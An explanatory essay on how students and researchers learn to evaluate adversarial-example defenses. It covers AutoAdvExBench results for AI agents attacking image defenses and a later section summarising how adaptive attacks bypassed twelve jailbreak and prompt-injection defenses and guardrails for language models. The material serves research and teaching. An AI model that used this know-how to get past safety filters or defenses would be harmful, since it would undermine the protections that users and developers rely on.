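In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin published a set of exercises through Google's research division under the title "Self-study course in evaluating adversarial robustness". The course gives learners real defenses from the research literature in code that is as simple and easy to analyze as possible. Carlini and colleagues also tested AI agents on the exercises in their paper on AutoAdvExBench, where they compare the exercises to capture-the-flag challenges, the puzzles that security professionals use for training. In research code, the weakness may be buried in a thousand irrelevant lines, while the simplified code lets learners spend their time on the defense itself.

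The benchmark contains 24 implementations from the course, which classify between 52% and 93% of unaltered images correctly. They probably represent only about a dozen different defenses, because the results include ten pairs of exercises with identical accuracy on unaltered images, to three decimals, and the exercise numbers in each pair differ by 11.

The agents only had to cut a defense's accuracy to less than half its normal level, which would be a lenient standard for a student. On one exercise, where the defense's normal accuracy was 85.8%, one agent cut accuracy to 42.0%, just below the required 42.9%, and another cut it to 10.5%. A student who stopped at the passing mark would have overestimated the defense's robust accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

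### A worked exercise

The agents in AutoAdvExBench followed four steps, which Carlini and colleagues say mirror how a person breaks a defense. A small invented exercise shows what a student would do at each step.

The defense takes an image of three pixels with values from 0 to 1. It changes each pixel to 1 if its value is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. It then computes a score from the new pixels $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$:

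$$s(u) = 2u_1 - 3u_2 + u_3 - 1.$$

The label is B if the score is positive and A otherwise. The student receives the image (0.45, 0.57, 0.20), whose correct label is A, and may change each pixel by at most 0.1.

When the student runs the defense, the three pixels become (0, 1, 0), the score is −4, and the label is A. The student should check that the original code gives the same result.

The thresholding has a derivative of zero, so the true gradient is also zero. With BPDA, the student treats that derivative as 1 and gets the gradient (2, −3, 1), so the attack should raise the first and third pixels and lower the second.

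Students then take a step of 0.1, which produces (0.55, 0.47, 0.30). The defense turns this into (1, 0, 0), which has a score of 1 and changes the label to B, so the direction was useful. This check matters because a replacement gradient can be nonzero and still wrong. In AutoAdvExBench, one model wrote a custom gradient that just returned the sum of the input pixels. In this exercise, that gradient would be 1.22 for all three pixels. Raising all of them produces (1, 1, 0) after thresholding, with a score of −2, and the label stays A.

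**Take many steps.** The student now repeats the attack with steps of 0.02.

| Steps taken | Image | After thresholding | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.45, 0.57, 0.20) | (0, 1, 0) | −4 | A |
| 1 | (0.47, 0.55, 0.22) | (0, 1, 0) | −4 | A |
| 2 | (0.49, 0.53, 0.24) | (0, 1, 0) | −4 | A |
| 3 | (0.51, 0.51, 0.26) | (1, 1, 0) | −2 | A |
| 4 | (0.53, 0.49, 0.28) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | B |

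After two steps the score has not moved, and a student who stopped there might conclude that the defense works.

The exercise is small enough to solve by hand, so the student can check the attack's result against the right answer, which people usually don't know in advance for a real defense. The label changes only if the second pixel falls by at least 0.07, so an attack with a budget of 0.05 should fail.

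The student can also try the classifier without the thresholding. Its score on the original image is −1.61, and a budget of 0.1 can raise that by at most 0.6, so the label stays A, which means the thresholding made this image easier to attack.

### Three tasks that an assignment can set

An assignment can ask students to implement a known attack, to run a standard suite such as AutoAttack, or to design an attack for an unfamiliar defense. These tasks teach different things. On the three-pixel defense, for example, a student who implements PGD correctly will find a gradient of zero and an image that never changes. AutoAttack would probably succeed, because one of its four attacks uses no gradients and about one in 27 random guesses within the budget is adversarial. But the student could get this result without learning why the gradient attacks failed. To design an attack, the student has to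 find the thresholding and work out how to get around it.

Implementing known attacks seems to be the most common task. The University of Idaho's *CS502 Adversarial Machine Learning Syllabus* lists implementing attacks and defenses, on both general and medical images, as a learning outcome. *Introducing the XLab AI Security Guide* expects students to turn high-level descriptions of algorithms into working PyTorch code. The guide also aims to teach some research taste by taking students through the history of defenses and the attacks that broke them. The fall 2025 course Trustworthy AI announced its first homework in *Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a lecture on generating adversarial examples and adversarial training, so the homework probably asks for one or both of these methods.

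*Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes itself as a reproducible study that students can follow, and it deliberately uses known attacks rather than developing stronger ones. Because earlier defenses had failed under better attacks, it uses both the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and it describes simple preprocessing defenses only as partial mitigations. This is more careful than many of the papers that first proposed such defenses, but even a partial benefit is uncertain unless the attacks take the preprocessing into account.

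Some student projects compare several known attacks. In 2022 D. O. Kuzmenko, a student at a Ukrainian university, wrote *Adversarial robustness and attacks in Deep Learning* as coursework. It covers all four of AutoAttack's attacks and several others, and tests known attacks on three published defenses. A project like this gives a student comparable results and experience with real models, but it doesn't require a new idea about any defense. *AC297R*, a class project with Google Brain, was meant to make adversarial examples easier to learn about, and its students tested some experimental defenses. Such a test could involve any of the three tasks, depending on whether the students adapted their attacks.

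Courses with larger projects leave room for students to design an attack. An earlier edition of the National Taiwan University course, *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning, Fall 2020* (2020), had two programming assignments, each worth 15% of the grade. The first came out on the day the class covered the 2018 paper. A group project counted for 40%. One suggested format was to tackle an open problem, and the attempt did "not necessarily need to be successful". Accepting failed attempts suits attack research, where many attempts fail, and removes one reason for students to exaggerate their results. But a group could instead compare algorithms from several papers or write a literature survey.

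Designing an attack also takes time. In *Projet IA*, Vérine and Delattre (2025) scheduled three practical sessions on robustness, of about three and a half hours each, within two days at Université Paris Dauphine. That is roughly four times as long as Carlini needed for the detector he broke on screen, but he had years of experience, and students would still be learning the tools.

The Google course is the clearest example of an assignment built around unfamiliar defenses. Students can get similar practice by planning attacks on the defenses in the case studies by Tramèr and colleagues, but they don't have to run those attacks, and the solution appears only a few paragraphs later.

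### How AutoAdvExBench compares exercises with research code

AutoAdvExBench let researchers compare success on the Google exercises with success on published research code. Carlini and colleagues began with almost all of the 612,495 papers that appeared on one preprint server in ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might propose defenses. The researchers discarded papers with no link to code, then chose by hand 211 that certainly proposed defenses, had code available, and differed enough from one another.

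They then tried to run the code. Most of it still didn't work after a few hours, usually because it needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions for installing it or training the model. They got the code from 46 of the 211 papers (22%) to work. Some of these papers propose several defenses or have more than one implementation, so the final set contains 51 implementations.

An agent can receive the paper, its code, a working version of the defense, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return versions of those images altered within the budget, using any method. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST.

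The preprint reported results for several models early in 2025, and Carlini and colleagues added newer ones in the conference version that year.

| Agent | Exercises broken (of 24) | Real defenses broken (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is approximate because the preprint gives the number of real defenses broken as 6 in one place and 9 in another. Even if the correct count is 9, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke only 17% of the real defenses, far below its result on the exercises.

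Carlini and colleagues conclude in their summary for general readers that an agent's performance on the exercises does not transfer predictably to real defenses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the exercises but worse on real defenses. It also came close to Opus 4 on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses.

These scores are also more than a year old. Given the attacks that agents invented in *Claudini*, current agents would probably break more than 37% of the real image defenses.

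### Why research code was harder

Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more real defenses than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, largely because it got more of their code to run. Once a defense ran, the newer model was no more likely to break it. According to Carlini and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 defenses working and broke 11 (35%), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 15 working and broke 6 (40%).

The two sets also differ in how many of their defenses anyone can break. The exercises exist so that learners can practice attacks, and at least one agent broke 20 of the 24 in the preprint. The other four were probably two defenses in two versions each, since they form two of the pairs with identical accuracy. Some of the real defenses are robust. Even AutoAttack, for example, left the network of Mądry and colleagues with slightly more than half its normal accuracy, which would not count as a break. The best agents left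 four other adversarially trained real defenses with between 57% and 62%, and there may be no attack that would bring them below half.

Carlini and colleagues don't discuss this when they compare the two sets. If ten of the 51 real defenses were impossible to break by their rule, the combined agents would have broken 46% of the rest, compared with 37% of all 51. That is still well below 87%, so genuine robustness explains only part of the gap.

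The agents in the preprint sometimes attacked research code effectively, but they failed against some real defenses that people had already broken. None of them lowered the accuracy of the detector that Carlini broke in his recording. Their best attack on Turning a Weakness into a Strength reduced accuracy from 49.1% to 36.4%, whereas the attack by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to 0%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All from 85% to 2%, close to the result of the best attack designed by hand.

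In early tests, Carlini and colleagues gave the agents the defense papers, but this did not improve the agents' attacks and sometimes made them worse. For defenses that other researchers had already broken, giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke fewer defenses with guidance from a second model, which reviewed the attack after every five actions, than it did alone.

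Dividing the work into steps helped much more. When models had to write a complete attack in one go, none succeeded, even with eight attempts per defense. With up to 30 rounds to fix their own errors, three models broke three defenses between them. The agents that followed the four steps broke 14 of the 51 between them. They could also run their code and check each step before moving on, as a student would in a well-structured exercise.

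### What the gap suggests about students

AutoAdvExBench tested language models, which may struggle with different things than students do. The agents kept calling functions that did not exist in the old version of TensorFlow and spent most of their time on the resulting errors, whereas a student might look up the right function or ask someone who had used the library. The exercises had also been public since 2020, so the models may have seen discussions of them during training, which would inflate their scores.

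The best evidence about people comes from the construction of the benchmark, during which experienced researchers gave up on 165 of the 211 defenses because they could not get the code to work in a reasonable time. Students who try to evaluate a published defense will run into the same obstacle, and clean exercises don't prepare them for it. After such exercises, they may be able to recognize a useless gradient but not find the line of research code that causes it.

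Clean exercises are still useful, because a beginner who spends a whole assignment installing an old library learns nothing about adaptive attacks. The simplified code in the Google course avoids that problem. But a course that aims to prepare students for real evaluations should also include some research code. A defense that other researchers have already broken would be a good choice, because students could compare their results with a published attack.

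Students could also learn from the agents' failed attacks. The website *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* has logs of the agents' attempts, sorted by model, defense and outcome. A student could read the log of a failed attack, find the step where it went wrong and try to fix it. This would give practice in diagnosing failed attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues treat as a central part of the method.

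## How much of the lesson students and researchers have absorbed

Researchers who have absorbed the lesson of 2018 know that a new defense should be tested with an adaptive attack, try to carry one out, and make it strong enough that its failure is evidence for the defense. Some may know this without trying an attack, or try one that is too weak. An exam could test the knowledge, and a paper's evaluation section shows whether anyone tried an adaptive attack. But it often becomes clear that the attack was weak only when someone else finds a better one.

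### Evidence from students

No published study appears to test whether students can evaluate a defense adaptively. Google's exercises would suit such a study because researchers could compare each student's result with the best known attack. However, the published scores on these exercises come from AI agents.

The closest study concerns a different kind of attack. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, gave 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University two capture-the-flag challenges, with 15 minutes for each. In the harder one, students misled a bakery's chatbot, which learned from their messages, into mistaking one product for another. The students rated their agreement with four statements before and after the challenges. Afterward, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security, and more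 thought such challenges were a good way to learn about machine learning. Their interest in machine learning did not change, and they agreed slightly less that the challenges were a good way to learn security.

These answers record opinions rather than skill, and the challenges contained no defense to evaluate. The students were also volunteers already interested in security. Nearly all had tried earlier capture-the-flag challenges, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning from them.

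Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals. Concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with a background in security (p = 0.017 for education and 0.035 for work experience) but not with a background in machine learning (p = 0.101 for education and 0.056 for work experience). This fits Biggio's remark that security researchers are more suspicious. But the sample was small, and neither security result would pass the usual correction for six comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008.

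In *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, Young and Krishnamurthi studied a more general skill, the ability to analyze a computing system as an attacker would. They gave students in an introductory course questions about systems well beyond their technical knowledge. A student could be good at this kind of analysis and still not recognize a masked gradient.

Published papers are only indirect evidence about teaching. Teams of authors write them, choose what to report, and seldom mention which courses they took.

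### Image defenses from 2017 to 2020

Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They cited the study of ten detectors for 2017 and the obfuscated-gradients paper for 2018, so those figures probably describe the small groups of defenses in those studies, not the whole literature.

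| Year | Defenses examined | Share whose inventors had tried an adaptive attack | Result when outsiders attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ten detectors | Close to zero | A fully informed attacker beat all ten |
| 2018 | Nine ICLR defenses | One third | Six failed completely and one partially |
| 2020 | Thirteen defenses from three conferences | Nearly all | All thirteen lost much of their claimed accuracy |

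Within three years, researchers normally attempted an adaptive attack, but their attempts were still too weak. Sharing code had also become normal. Code for all thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked was public or available on request, whereas complete code had been available for only four of the nine defenses in the 2018 paper. Tramèr and colleagues also contacted the inventors of all thirteen defenses before submitting their paper. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and that team did not respond to the first message.

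In his 2019 keynote *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini had already called this pattern "Cargo Cult Evaluations". The phrase recalls Feynman's "cargo cult science", which copies the outward form of research without its self-criticism. According to the slides, going through the motions is not enough for a proper security evaluation. Someone who tests a new defense with an old attack, unchanged, does what the checklist seems to ask but learns little about the defense.

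### Test-time defenses and Sabre

Later re-evaluations of image defenses found the same problem. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defenses that run an optimization each time they classify an image, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. Standard attacks work poorly on these defenses, and even BPDA becomes less accurate over many steps. The table names each defense by its first author and gives its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

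| Defense | Reported | Re-measured | Same network without the defense | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang (2021) | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Wu (2021) | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra (2022) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Hwang (2021) | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao (2021) | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Chen (2021) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Shi (2020) | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
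| Qian (2021) | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Yoon (2021) | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The perturbation budget is 8/255, except for Chen's defense, where it is 2/255. All nine claims were too high. The first five defenses were added to networks that were already robust, and their accuracy fell by 5 to 13 points. None of the five was more robust than the network underneath, and four were less robust. The other four use networks with little or no robustness of their own, and their accuracy fell by 29 to 52 points. Yoon's defense is the only one with a large measured gain over its network, although 33.7% is an upper bound.

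Kang's defense shows how a serious attempt can go wrong. Kang and his coauthors ran AutoAttack on the defended model. They also ran it on the undefended network, which had been adversarially trained with TRADES, and tried the resulting images on the defense. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, and it failed on the undefended network so often that most of the "adversarial" images were unaltered. In a test on 1,000 images, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy with this method. They then used APGD to alter every image, and accuracy fell to 52.2%. Kang and his coauthors knew they needed a strong attack and chose a respected one, but they apparently did not check the images it returned.

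Carlini's 2024 break of Sabre required no new attack. The sanity tests in the 2019 guideline would have exposed the impossible accuracies in Sabre's evaluation, so neither its developers nor the paper's reviewers seem to have applied them.

### Defenses against backdoors

The norm of attempting adaptive attacks spread unevenly to other parts of machine learning security. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training so that it behaves normally until an input contains a secret trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers that proposed defenses against backdoors and found that researchers almost never tested their defenses against an attacker who knew about the defense.

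Of the 183 papers, 181 came from nine leading conferences on security and AI, including ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. By the review's yearly counts, 174 of those 181 appeared in 2021 or later, after the guideline and the case studies of adaptive attacks. About 80% of the 183 came with source code, so researchers followed that recommendation of the guideline far more often than another. Many evaluations also used easy datasets. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet.

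Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on a selection of the defenses. Performance varied substantially with the dataset, network and attack. Some defenses did much worse than their inventors had claimed when tested on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Defenses for language models mostly address jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model produce something its developer prohibits. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, so that the model works against its own user. Researchers who propose a defense usually report the attack success rate, where lower is better.

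In *The Attacker Moves Second*, released as a preprint in October 2025 and later published at USENIX Security 2026, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve coauthors attacked twelve such defenses. The original papers on most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers, choosing the methods they thought most likely to work on each defense, and did not need a fundamentally new attack.

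| How the defense works | Defenses | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters inputs or outputs with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
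| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

These rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers tested different defenses on different benchmarks. They also allowed themselves a lot of computation, since they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

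An automated search that used no information about MELON succeeded against it 76% of the time, and the rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the published method and its implementation. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time in a static evaluation on a fixed benchmark, compared with 96% for an adaptive attack on the same benchmark.

More than 500 people took part in a competition to break some of the defenses. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded every time. Someone who tests their own defense with only the automated search can therefore miss successful attacks. The result doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program, because it combines the efforts of many people.

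Nasr and colleagues conclude that adaptive evaluation of language-model defenses is "strictly *worse*" than adversarial machine learning was a decade earlier. They say most people who propose defenses reuse fixed lists of old attacks or run general-purpose attacks without adapting them. The comparison seems too harsh, because hardly any defenses faced adaptive attacks in 2017 either. A fairer conclusion is that testing image defenses with adaptive attacks had become the norm by 2020, but this norm did not carry over to language models.

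Ignorance of the norm does not explain every case. David Wagner, one of the three authors of the 2018 paper, also coauthored StruQ and MetaSecAlign, so someone who understands the lesson can still help build a defense that a later attack defeats. Circuit Breakers had also been tested against an attack designed to be stronger than a fixed list. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler needed only three changes to an attack from its original evaluation to raise the attack's success rate to 100% on both released models.

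The inventors of the twelve defenses do not appear to have published a reply. But Chawin Sitawarin, another coauthor of StruQ, was one of the main contributors to the study that broke it.

### Defense papers and audits in 2026

Papers from 2026 show growing awareness that defenses need adaptive evaluation. *Revisiting JBShield* calls it a prerequisite for credible claims about language-model safety. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares existing defenses under fixed attacks and under attacks that change after each failure, and uses the gap in results to find out why the defenses fail. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* refines its attacks separately for each defense and gives the attacker knowledge of the defense's prompts and decision rules. It also cites an earlier study that bypassed all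 eight prompt-injection defenses it examined.

But despite this awareness, adaptive evaluation is not yet general practice. In April 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* found that most evaluations still used a fixed attack strategy, and that most did not report how often the defense blocked legitimate behavior. A defense that stops 95% of attacks but also flags 40% of legitimate actions would be impractical, and the published results would usually not show this.

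Two recent attempts at adaptive evaluation show how hard it is to judge one's own attack. *MINE* (2026) proposes a filter that removes suspicious passages from a document before a language model uses it. Its inventors designed an attack that assumes full knowledge of the filter, and ran all the defenses in their comparison on the same altered documents. They concluded that MINE was the only usable defense under this attack. However, the attack was designed to get past MINE, so it was not adapted to the other defenses. They also tested MINE against only one adaptive attack, whereas an attacker could try another if the first failed.

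The other attempt, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), concerns a more promising type of defense. An out-of-band defense uses rules outside the language model to limit what an AI agent may do, so a harmful action can fail even if the model has been fooled. In a preliminary test of one such defense, the original attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive attack 2.6%. This defense may be an exception to the pattern of the twelve defenses, but 2.6% is not a reliable estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. An adaptive attacker can always reuse the original attack, so adaptation should never lower the best success rate. The drop may be due to chance, since the sample size was only three, or the adaptive attack may have been weak.

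A strong adaptive attack also does not reveal every faulty evaluation. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines guardrails (components that block harmful requests or answers) and describes an error in what the evaluation gives the defense to process. With the same attack, prompts, defense and judge, the guardrail had a significant benefit in either three of four test conditions or none, depending on which text the evaluation placed in one internal slot. The guideline limits what an evaluation may hide from the attacker, but it has no matching rule about what the evaluation may give the defense. This seems to be one of the new kinds of mistake that Carlini and his coauthors expected.

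### What broken defenses reveal about the rest

It is tempting to conclude from these studies that nearly all defenses have faulty evaluations. That would follow more easily if researchers had picked the defenses at random. If the thirteen defenses of 2020 had been a random sample and a share $p$ of all defenses were flawed, the chance of drawing thirteen flawed ones would be $p^{13}$. For that chance to be at least 5%,

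$$p \ge 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.79.$$

If the thirteen defenses had been a random sample, breaking them all would be strong evidence that at least 79% of similar defenses were flawed. But Tramèr and colleagues chose them for variety, and if two defenses seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. Nasr and his coauthors also selected for variety. If attackers looked at 100 defenses, chose the ten that seemed weakest and broke them all, the true share of flawed defenses could be anything from 10% to 100%.

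The 2018 study is less open to this objection because it covered every defense at ICLR 2018 that met its criteria. It is good evidence about that conference but weak evidence about other conferences or later years.

Re-evaluations are also rare. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one for every ten papers that proposed defenses. A researcher who fails to break a defense has less to publish than one who succeeds, so failed attacks may be missing from the record. On the other hand, outsiders can only test code that runs, and most of the code that Carlini and colleagues tried for AutoAdvExBench did not. If inventors who release working code also test their defenses more carefully, the defenses nobody has re-examined could be weaker than those outsiders have broken.

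Measuring how well courses teach the lesson would require comparing researchers who had learned to break defenses with similar researchers who had not. Knowing exactly how many defenses fail would not be enough, because people who recently moved into language-model research may never have encountered the lesson. Few of the recent courses in the sample of reading lists include the 2018 paper.

### Incentives and cost

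Weak attacks could remain common in published papers even if most researchers knew how to build strong ones, because researchers who break their own defense rarely publish it. Suppose ten teams each invent a defense that doesn't work. Eight find an attack that breaks their own defense and give up, while two miss the attack and publish. All the published evaluations are then faulty, even though every team was honest and most tested their defense well.

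In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers often suspect that an evaluation is insufficient, even without evidence. Authors rarely have time to run more attacks during the short review period, so the suspicion leads to rejection. Eykholt and his colleagues believe this leaves authors with little motivation to improve their defenses.

A strong evaluation can also require a lot of computation or many people. One standard gradient attack on language models sends 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a short piece of text. The slowest of the nine test-time defenses takes 518 times as long to run as the network alone, and an attacker has to run it again at every step. Most academic teams could not afford a competition with 500 human attackers. Nasr and colleagues suggest two measures that need fewer resources: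 inventors should spend some time attacking their own defense by hand, and they should make it easy for outsiders to attack it.

The effort that adaptive evaluation takes does not explain all the failures. Several of the thirteen defenses examined in 2020 failed under ordinary attacks with better settings, and the fault in Sabre was a single line of code.

### Goals that are harder to define

Some of the difficulty comes from the problems themselves. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on image classifiers with attacks on language models. An image attack has a clear goal (a wrong label) and a clear limit (such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255). A language model can produce any text, and people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. The attacker can usually write any prompt and, if the model's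 weights are public, can retrain it.

Attacks on language models are harder to automate because text consists of separate words or word fragments, so an attacker can't nudge it slightly in the direction of a gradient. At the time of the paper, people still found better attacks than programs did. Developers also change commercial models without notice, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

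Measuring the result is also harder. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attack can fool both the defense and the judge. The judge's scores can also be biased toward certain defenses. In an extreme case, a defense could run the same judge internally and block every answer it labels harmful. That defense would get a perfect score even if it let through every harmful answer the judge missed.

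Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of research could bring little meaningful progress. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on smaller, precisely defined problems, as the field did with limits on pixel changes. Demonstrations of real harm can be useful without such precision. They also acknowledge the view that preventing a jailbreak might be simpler than resisting adversarial examples, because the model only has to avoid certain behavior in every context, whereas an image classifier has to give every label in the right context. Others think a combination of imperfect protections may be safe enough in practice.

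Vague goals do not explain all the results on language models. Attacks on StruQ were judged by whether the model produced a fixed phrase, and attacks on Data Sentinel by accuracy on a second classification task. Researchers can check both without deciding what counts as harmful. The designers of these defenses could have measured precisely how well a stronger attack worked, but they still had to find such an attack.

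### The complaint of unequal standards

Some researchers think the lesson of 2018 has been taken too far. Eykholt and colleagues complain that reviewers expect a defense to be almost perfect against an attacker with full access to the model, yet accept attacks that would be unrealistic in practice. Their example is a 2023 paper on evading software that detects improper access to hospital records, in which the attacker is a doctor or nurse with full access to the detection model. Even the version with partial knowledge assumes the attacker knows about 30% of a week's access log, or nearly 25,000 requests, while a physician who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140.

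Eykholt and his coauthors argue that researchers should protect the whole system, not just the model. An attacker usually has to send many unusual queries to find an adversarial example, and a company could notice them and respond. The standard white-box test does not account for this chance to detect and stop an attack.

This is a reasonable objection to some threat models, but not to adaptive attacks. Under the guideline, a defense meant for real security should already have a realistic attacker in its threat model, and critics should stay within that model. An attacker with limited access can still adapt to the defense. Defenses that monitor queries therefore need adaptive testing too, as later findings against Blacklight and similar defenses show.

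In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) classified the papers cited in 16 survey articles and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio averaged 2.15 to 1 in the 15 further surveys where he could calculate it. He attributes the imbalance partly to unequal standards, under which one success against one model can be enough for an attack paper, while a defense has to work across many models and attacks without making the system much less useful.

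These counts are consistent with the estimate of one re-evaluation for every ten defense papers, because Zhang includes any paper whose main contribution is an attack, such as one that finds a new weakness in an undefended model. Many of the papers counted may not check a published defense.

The counts also don't show that reviewers are stricter with defenses, because they cover only cited papers, not submissions or rejections. In Zhang's sample, the main security conferences published two to three and a half times as many attack papers as defense papers, but defense papers were in the majority at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, where the thirteen defenses of 2020 had appeared. Many backdoor defenses also reached leading conferences without an adaptive test, which would be hard to explain if reviewers everywhere demanded near-perfect defenses.

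Defense papers face a higher standard than attack papers partly for a logical reason, not an unfair one. One example can prove that an attack works, but a claim that a defense works covers every attack its threat model allows. Even if reviewers asked for more realistic attack papers, as Eykholt and colleagues want, defenses would still need just as much evidence.
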